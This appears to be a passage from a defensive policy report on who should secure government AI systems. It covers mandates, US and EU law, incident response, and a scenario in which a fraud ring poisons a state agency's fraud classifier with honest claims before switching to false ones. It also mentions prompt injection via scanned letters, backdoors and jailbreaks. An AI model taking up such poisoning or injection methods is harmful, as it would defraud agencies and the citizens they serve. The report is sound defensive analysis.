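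A public body that buys such a model doesn't have to negotiate for this protection, but it can't easily check how well the protection works. The duty doesn't set which records an assistant may open, and it doesn't prevent a citizen's letter from carrying a hidden instruction. It also doesn't cover a small fraud classifier, which is not a general-purpose model.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the differences in what the model's provider, the maker of the finished system and the organisation using it know. For example, a provider may know that its model sometimes obeys text in scanned images, while only the agency knows that its agent reads scanned letters and can change addresses. The Act's separate obligations for high-risk systems might narrow these differences, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

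### Contracts and permissions in place of model tests

An agency that buys a hosted assistant has fewer ways to test the model and more work to do on the contract and its own controls. Someone has to secure the right terms before the agency signs. Afterwards, the agency must restrict the assistant's account, collect the logs, respond to notices and be ready to cut the connection. A general security office can do most of this with help from a procurement lawyer, so a small agency with two purchased systems has good reason to leave AI security with that office.

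A shared team is still better placed than a single agency to test the model itself. GSA already runs performance tests on leading models for USAi, a platform that offers agencies several chatbots, and CAISI evaluates models' security. A tester acting for the whole government also has more bargaining power. A supplier that would refuse white-box access to an agency with 200 users might grant it to avoid losing all its federal customers.

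Supporters of specialists can object that a right to test does little for an office that has no tests to run. Zava, writing for private companies, says the evaluation period is "just a countdown" for a buyer without its own tests. The officials buying the system for veterans' claims told GAO they struggled even to set criteria for choosing a vendor, because they lacked technical expertise. That agency needed a specialist before it signed a contract. A badly written requirement can stay in force until the contract ends.

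A shared tester wouldn't fully solve this. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't yet exist. Each agency would also still have to test its own connections to records. When an agency buys a system that the supplier runs, the general office loses some of its usual advantages because it can't patch the supplier's servers or search their logs.

The objection is convincing for an agent that can change citizens' records, and for a custom classifier that a contractor trains on the agency's data. For these purchases, someone who understands machine learning should help write the requirements and prepare tests on data the vendor has never seen, as OMB advises. A small agency could borrow that person from a shared unit for a few weeks before signing, and again whenever the supplier replaces the model. For an assistant that only searches public documents, standard terms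 and tight permissions are probably enough.

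## The duties and powers an AI security mandate must contain

A team that secures AI depends on people it doesn't manage. Data scientists train the models, a procurement office signs the contracts, a system owner runs each service, and a supplier may hold the weights. Any of them can refuse a request for data or ignore a warning unless the head of the agency has given the team a written mandate, which sets out its duties, powers, budget and reporting line. A CISO's office, an in-house specialist unit and a shared unit all need much the same mandate, though a shared unit also needs the consent of each agency it serves.

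### Duties and powers

A duty is work the security team must do, such as testing a fraud classifier. A power lets the team require others to do something, such as hand over the classifier's training data. Agencies find it easier to assign duties than to grant powers, because a new power for one office usually limits another. But if the team must test the classifier and can't demand the data, it can test only what it can reach, and managers may mistake this partial test for a full one.

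| What the mandate should contain | Duty or power | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete inventory of AI systems | Duty, with a power to make other offices report | Nobody tests a model that the team has never heard of |
| A say before purchase | Power | The agency signs a contract that doesn't allow security tests |
| Access to training data, weights, logs and staff | Power | The team can check the servers but can't investigate poisoning |
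| Testing before launch and after each change | Duty | Managers rely on a clean result for a version no longer in use |
| Restricting or stopping a system | Power | The model keeps approving false claims while managers discuss it |
| Monitoring | Duty | The agency first hears of an attack from the police |
| Incident response | Duty, with powers agreed in advance | Staff retrain the model and overwrite the evidence |
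| Reporting | Duty | Other agencies with the same product get no warning |
| Training for other staff | Duty | A caseworker sees an odd pattern and tells nobody |
| A protected budget | Neither, but the rest depends on it | Testing stops at the first spending cut |

An inventory should record each model's version, the source of its training data, the accounts it uses and what those accounts are allowed to change. The team also needs to know about AI that the agency gets without a purchase, such as the chatbot a vendor added to GSA's building-maintenance software.

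US agencies already have a purchasing procedure that an AI security team could join. They must complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable personal information, as GAO explains in *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026). An agency could add questions about attacks on the model at the same point. It would also have to forbid the contracting officer from signing until someone has answered them. Otherwise, staff will treat the form as paperwork to complete after choosing a supplier.

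"After each change" needs a definition, because an agency that retrains a model every month can't repeat a full red-team exercise each time. After routine retraining, the mandate could require only a short check of the model's scores for each group of claims and its response to a set of known attacks. A new data source, a new supplier model or a new permission for an agent would require the full exercise.

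The budget has to match these duties. Suppose an agency has eight models and retrains each of them monthly. If a short check after each retraining takes one person two days, the checks take 8 × 12 × 2 = 192 days a year. One full test of each model per year, at 15 days apiece, adds 120. The total is 312 days, but one employee works about 220, so a single specialist could not do all this work, even before handling any incidents or purchases.

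A legal safeguard can protect a testing team from being cut quietly. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes one for ordinary security testers, under which the defence secretary can't eliminate certain red teams without first sending Congress a certification. The same law sets mandatory time limits for officials who authorise cloud services. Such limits reduce delay, but they can also push a system into use before a small testing team has tested it. A mandate should therefore give testers a deadline that falls before the official's own.

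### Advice and decisions

If the AI security team only advises, the authorising official can ignore it without anyone else knowing. But a team with a veto would have an incentive to refuse anything doubtful, because it would take the blame for a successful attack but not for late benefit payments.

One compromise is to let the team restrict a system on its own authority for five working days, after which the official must either extend the restriction or lift it and sign a written explanation. This gives the team time to investigate and leaves the final decision with the official. Even five days without benefits can leave a claimant unable to pay rent, so the mandate should require the mildest measure that contains the attack and should not let the team suspend payments to everyone.

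A shared unit can rarely have this power because the agencies it serves answer to different ministers or elected officials. It needs a named person in each agency with the authority to act on its warnings, and a deputy for when that person is away.

### Section 1512 of the US defence law

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered something close to a mandate of this kind for the Defense Department. It gave the defence secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI that covers five elements.

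The department has to protect its systems against threats specific to AI. The section lists model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide code in model files. The list isn't exhaustive, and it omits data poisoning. "Model tampering" would probably cover a contractor who plants a backdoor. It fits less well with a fraud ring that files honest claims, because the ring never touches the model.

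The policy must also apply security measures throughout a system's life. This requirement would support testing after each update and deleting old weights, but the section doesn't specify when the department must test or what it must delete.

The mandate also includes adopting frameworks that industry recognises, and the department chooses which ones. This would be familiar to a general security office, which already chooses its controls from published catalogues.

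The element closest to the ten-item list requires standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A testing standard is useful, but it doesn't appoint a tester or give anyone the right to inspect a model's weights.

Finally, the policy must require training that teaches staff to identify and reduce weaknesses specific to AI. The plan to train every cybersecurity worker in AI, which Vincent reported in November, could meet part of this requirement if the courses cover attacks on models.

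The five elements cover testing, monitoring and training. They don't mention an inventory, a say before systems are bought, access to data, the power to stop a system, incident response or a budget. The department is free to add all of these, and a good policy would, but Congress would have no clear grounds for complaint if the department left them out.

Section 1512 also names no new unit. It makes the secretary responsible but doesn't specify who will do the work. This looks deliberate, because Congress did specify who should lead elsewhere in the same law. Section 1533, which Apollo Research discusses in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), creates a cross-functional team under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to assess AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team's framework will include testing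 procedures and security requirements. The department could therefore get its security policy from one office and its security requirements for models from another. Apollo, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, welcomes both provisions and discloses that they relate to its own work.

### The report to Congress

Section 1512 also required the secretary to review how well the department's AI security works and send the findings to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess current practice, identify gaps, compare the department's policies with industry frameworks and recommend improvements. It must also examine commercial security tools and the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from hostile countries. The review of unauthorised software could provide part of the missing inventory, but only as it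 stood when the review was done.

The last required item is a list of any further legal powers, money or legislation that the department needs to carry out the policy. This list could show what the mandate lacks. But the report was due 11 weeks after the policy, so the department had to write its policy before it had to tell Congress what was wrong with existing practice. A department could avoid this problem by starting the review early.

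The section doesn't require the department to publish the policy or the report, and it sets no penalty for missing either deadline. An outsider therefore can't judge compliance from what the department has made public, and Congress would have to ask the department whether it complied.

### A mistake in a summary of the law

Section 1513, which deals with contractors, requires implementation as an extension or augmentation of existing cybersecurity frameworks. A summary by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, wrongly attributes this requirement to the section 1512 policy, where it would favour the general security office. The summary also lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but both come from section 1513.

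The difference matters when people cite the law to argue about who should be in charge. Congress told the department to build on what it had for contractors, as far as feasible, but asked only for recognised frameworks for the department's own systems. A specialist unit could follow those frameworks as easily as a CISO's office. In practice the department may well treat both alike, since one set of rules is simpler to run than two.

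### OMB's memorandum and the privacy gaps

OMB's 2025 memorandum on the use of AI, M-25-21, is the closest thing US civilian agencies have to a common mandate. It does better than section 1512 on several items. Agencies must keep an inventory, test high-impact systems before use, monitor them afterwards and train their operators. They must also stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

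That duty to stop depends on compliance, not on whether a model has been attacked, so it doesn't apply to a fully documented model with a backdoor. The memorandum also lets the officer who promotes the use of AI grant waivers, and that officer may find it hard to delay a popular project. An agency can correct for this by giving its security team the right to record an objection to a waiver and send it to the head of the agency. The memorandum allows this but doesn't require it. It also doesn't give any team the right to see training data or weights.

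GAO also found in March 2026 that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. In a three-day discussion held by GAO, 12 experts identified 13 such challenges. GAO chose the ten that OMB could reasonably address and compared them with five OMB documents, including this memorandum. The guidance fully addressed the need for skilled staff and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections. The other eight challenges include a lack of suitable technology and the loss of performance when an agency removes sensitive data.

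The challenges counted as "not fully" addressed include some that the guidance partly addressed, so the result is less damning than it may sound. The more serious finding for AI security is that OMB doesn't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. An official could complete a privacy review of a police model by checking who can open the database, without considering membership inference.

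GAO recommended that OMB update its guidance or help agencies share what they have learned, perhaps through the existing councils of chief AI officers and privacy officials. OMB did not comment on the draft. Sharing would take less work than new rules, but a council can only advise its members.

### European law and the ETSI standard

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their protections must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. A public body that builds a high-risk system for its own use also counts as a provider.

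A body that only uses such a system also has duties, including one that resembles the power to stop. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervising authority. The Act doesn't specify who inside the body makes that judgement. A caseworker, a security analyst and a programme manager could each leave it to the others unless the mandate names someone.

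None of this applies yet. For systems that help decide who receives public benefits, the start date has been postponed to December 2027. The Act's transitional rules give public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so a fraud classifier already in use could go several more years without meeting Article 15.

The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, already covers central government bodies, and member states can extend it to local ones. It exempts bodies that mainly work on defence, national security or law enforcement. NIS2 requires risk management, secure purchasing, attention to suppliers, and plans for handling incidents. Management must approve and oversee these measures and take training, which gives a security team someone senior to hold to account.

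NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. These deadlines suit an intrusion, which an agency often recognises within hours, but staff who suspect poisoning may need weeks to rule out ordinary changes in the data. One agency might send a warning on suspicion, while another might wait for certainty and report nothing for a month. The mandate should specify how much evidence an agency needs before the deadlines begin to run.

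EN 304 223, a European standard from ETSI, comes closest to the list of duties a mandate must contain. It grew out of a British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. They include an inventory of assets, security testing before release, records of data and models, monitoring for signs of poisoning, and the ability to restore a system to a known good state. Under the standard, a major update must be tested as if it were a new model.

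EN 304 223 also assigns each provision to a role, such as developer, system operator or data custodian. When an agency buys an assistant, the supplier and the agency therefore have separate tasks. A benefits agency that trains its own classifier fills all three roles, and the standard doesn't specify which office should take each one. The standard is voluntary, but an agency can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The European Commission has asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act.

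None of these US or European instruments gives a named security team inside an agency the power to demand a model's training data. An agency that wants its team to have that power will have to grant it itself.

### Who may act in an emergency

American guidance on incidents involving AI grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They cover drills, evidence, containment, limits on an agent's access, and notices to affected parties and the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also suit those that use them.

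Several of the three bodies' recommendations would fit directly into an agency's mandate. They recommend a written policy that links defined situations to planned responses, with software carrying out some of those responses automatically. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems, since a benefits agency, for example, might learn from a charity or a landlord that something is wrong with its decisions.

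But the guidance deals with "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do. If the agent obeys a planted prompt or a hidden backdoor, NIST, NSA and CISA count its action as instructed, so they do not treat the attack as the main cause of a control incident. The attacks most relevant to AI security therefore fall under the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which requires harm or imminent harm to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of law or security policy.

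Staff could argue about whether a ring's honest claims meet that definition, because each claim is lawful even though the plan behind them isn't. A mandate can avoid the argument by defining an incident to include any unexplained change in a model's behaviour that could affect people's rights or payments. This would produce some false alarms, because changes in benefit rules and rents can also affect how a model behaves. But under a narrower definition, the team couldn't open an investigation until it had proved an attack.

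CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published at the end of November, gives more direct advice on containment. It recommends that organisations name the people who may take containment steps during an incident, and approve and test those steps beforehand. The alert reports numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents, including at federal civilian agencies and state and local governments. It does not cover attacks on an agency's own models, but the advice works for those too.

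The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* uses figures from security companies to show why agencies need to respond quickly. One company reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another reported that attackers stole data within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated. An agency that has to find its authorising official on a Saturday night won't respond that fast. The FBI suggests deciding in advance which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service.

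It also suggests a small first exercise in which staff pick one service and two existing protections, try each protection, and check that an ordinary task still works. A benefits agency could cut off its AI agent's account and confirm that a caseworker can still change an address by hand. It could then switch its fraud classifier to the previous version and confirm that the agency still pays an ordinary claim.

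How fast an agency should respond depends on the attack, so a single emergency procedure would be too slow for some attacks or too hasty for others. An agent that changes hundreds of addresses in a night should lose its account automatically. A fraud classifier that has drifted for seven months will not get much worse in an afternoon, and hasty retraining could destroy the evidence.

The White House's 2025 AI plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). That favours a general security office, which already runs incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guidelines and that the responsibilities of model developers, organisations that deploy models, and users still need clarifying. Until they are clarified, an agency has to define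 them in its own mandate and contracts.

### Reporting programmes

When an agency reports an attack to a central body, other agencies can check for the same attack. The House Armed Services Committee included an AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program for the Defense Department in its proposals for the 2027 defence law. Covering both makes sense because staff often discover a flaw before an attacker does. A similar programme would have given FEMA officials somewhere to record the flaw they reported only to their vendor.

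The programme, like the proposed test-bed at NSA's centre, will exist only if the final defence law includes it. Aviation Week reported that the law was still unsettled on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives proposed in its own text a pilot of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. Such tools find sensitive data and show who can reach it, so they could help a team with access and monitoring, but they don't replace a duty to warn other agencies. The Senate bill on the department's largest AI contractors would add voluntary guidance to its reporting duties, according to Vincent. None of these proposals would give a state benefits agency a place to report a poisoned model.

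### A poisoned fraud model at a state agency

Suppose the fraud classifier from the poisoning example belongs to a US state's benefits agency. Neither OMB's memorandum nor the NSA's centre covers state agencies, so the state has to write its own mandate.

A fraud ring that runs a fake advice service has filed enough honest claims that the model no longer flags one group of claimants. The ring has now switched to false claims, and about 32 fraudulent claims a month come from that group. In a random audit, a caseworker finds two fraudulent claims from the same adviser.

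A data scientist retrains a copy of the model without that adviser's claims, and the group's score rises from 9.7% to 30%. This is strong evidence that the adviser's claims caused the drop, though not that anyone intended it. The agency must now decide what to do while it investigates.

Switching the model off would be a poor choice. It flags about 1,130 of the agency's 20,000 monthly claims and catches almost 280 frauds among them. Without it, caseworkers would have to investigate nearly 18 times as many claims or let most of those frauds through. Sending every claim in the affected group to a caseworker would add only about 38 investigations a month. A mandate whose only options were to leave a system alone or shut it down would make this measure harder to take.

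The agency should also pause the next retraining so that the new model doesn't learn from the ring's latest false claims. Staff need to save the current model, its training set and the logs as evidence before anyone repairs the data.

To repair the model, they could remove the ring's claims, correct the false labels, then retrain and test it. As a quicker, temporary fix, they could go back to the version from before the ring started, which still gives the group a score of 30%. That version is eight months old and may miss newer kinds of fraud, so the agency wouldn't want to keep it for long.

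| Step | General security office in charge | In-house specialist unit in charge | Shared unit helping the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Caseworkers notice, and a borrowed data scientist confirms | The unit, by comparing group scores each month | Caseworkers notice, and the shared unit confirms |
| Decides | Authorising official, on the CISO's advice | The unit for five days, then the authorising official | Authorising official, on the shared unit's advice |
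| Stops | General office pauses retraining; system owner sends the group to caseworkers | The unit orders both measures; the general office and system owner carry them out | The agency's general office and system owner |
| Repairs | Data scientists or the contractor | The unit, with the data scientists | Data scientists, with the shared unit testing the result |
| Informs citizens | Benefits managers, with the privacy official | Benefits managers, with the privacy official | Benefits managers, with the privacy official; the shared unit warns other agencies |
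| Most likely to stall at | **Detection**: no control has failed, so the office closes the report | **The decision**: a manager with payment targets overrules a small unit | **Detection**: lawyers must first agree that the unit may see claimants' records |

The general office could stall because everything it normally checks is in order, and two frauds from one adviser look like a matter for fraud investigators. The mandate could prevent this by requiring the office to call a named data scientist whenever staff report that a model's decisions look wrong.

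An in-house unit would probably recognise the problem sooner, but it may have only one person who can confirm it, and that person will sometimes be away. The unit also relies on the general office to block accounts. Unless the mandate obliges the general office to act within a set time, the unit may in practice only be able to request that a system be restricted.

With a shared unit, the agency can sign the data agreement and prepare a secure room before an attack. If it waits until it suspects one, negotiations could easily take months. Suppose each false claim pays $1,000 a month until the agency stops it, and 32 new ones start every month. Over three months of negotiations, the agency would lose $32,000, then $64,000, then $96,000, or $192,000 in all.

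The repair could be delayed under any of the three arrangements. If every new version of the model needs a new authorisation to operate, the poisoned version may keep running while the repaired one waits for approval. The mandate should let staff return to an earlier approved version at once and put the repaired model at the front of the approval queue.

Informing citizens is the step an agency is most likely to forget. About 210 people used the fake advice service to file honest claims, and the ring now has their personal details. The agency needs to warn them about identity theft and assure them that their benefits will continue. State data breach laws generally apply when someone takes personal data from an organisation without permission. These people gave their details to the ring themselves, so the agency may have no legal duty to tell them.

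The police may also ask the agency to keep quiet until they have arrested the ring. That can be a good reason for a short delay, but each extra week gives the ring more time to use the stolen identities. The mandate should name the official who can agree to the delay and require a new decision every week, so that the agency doesn't put off the letters indefinitely.
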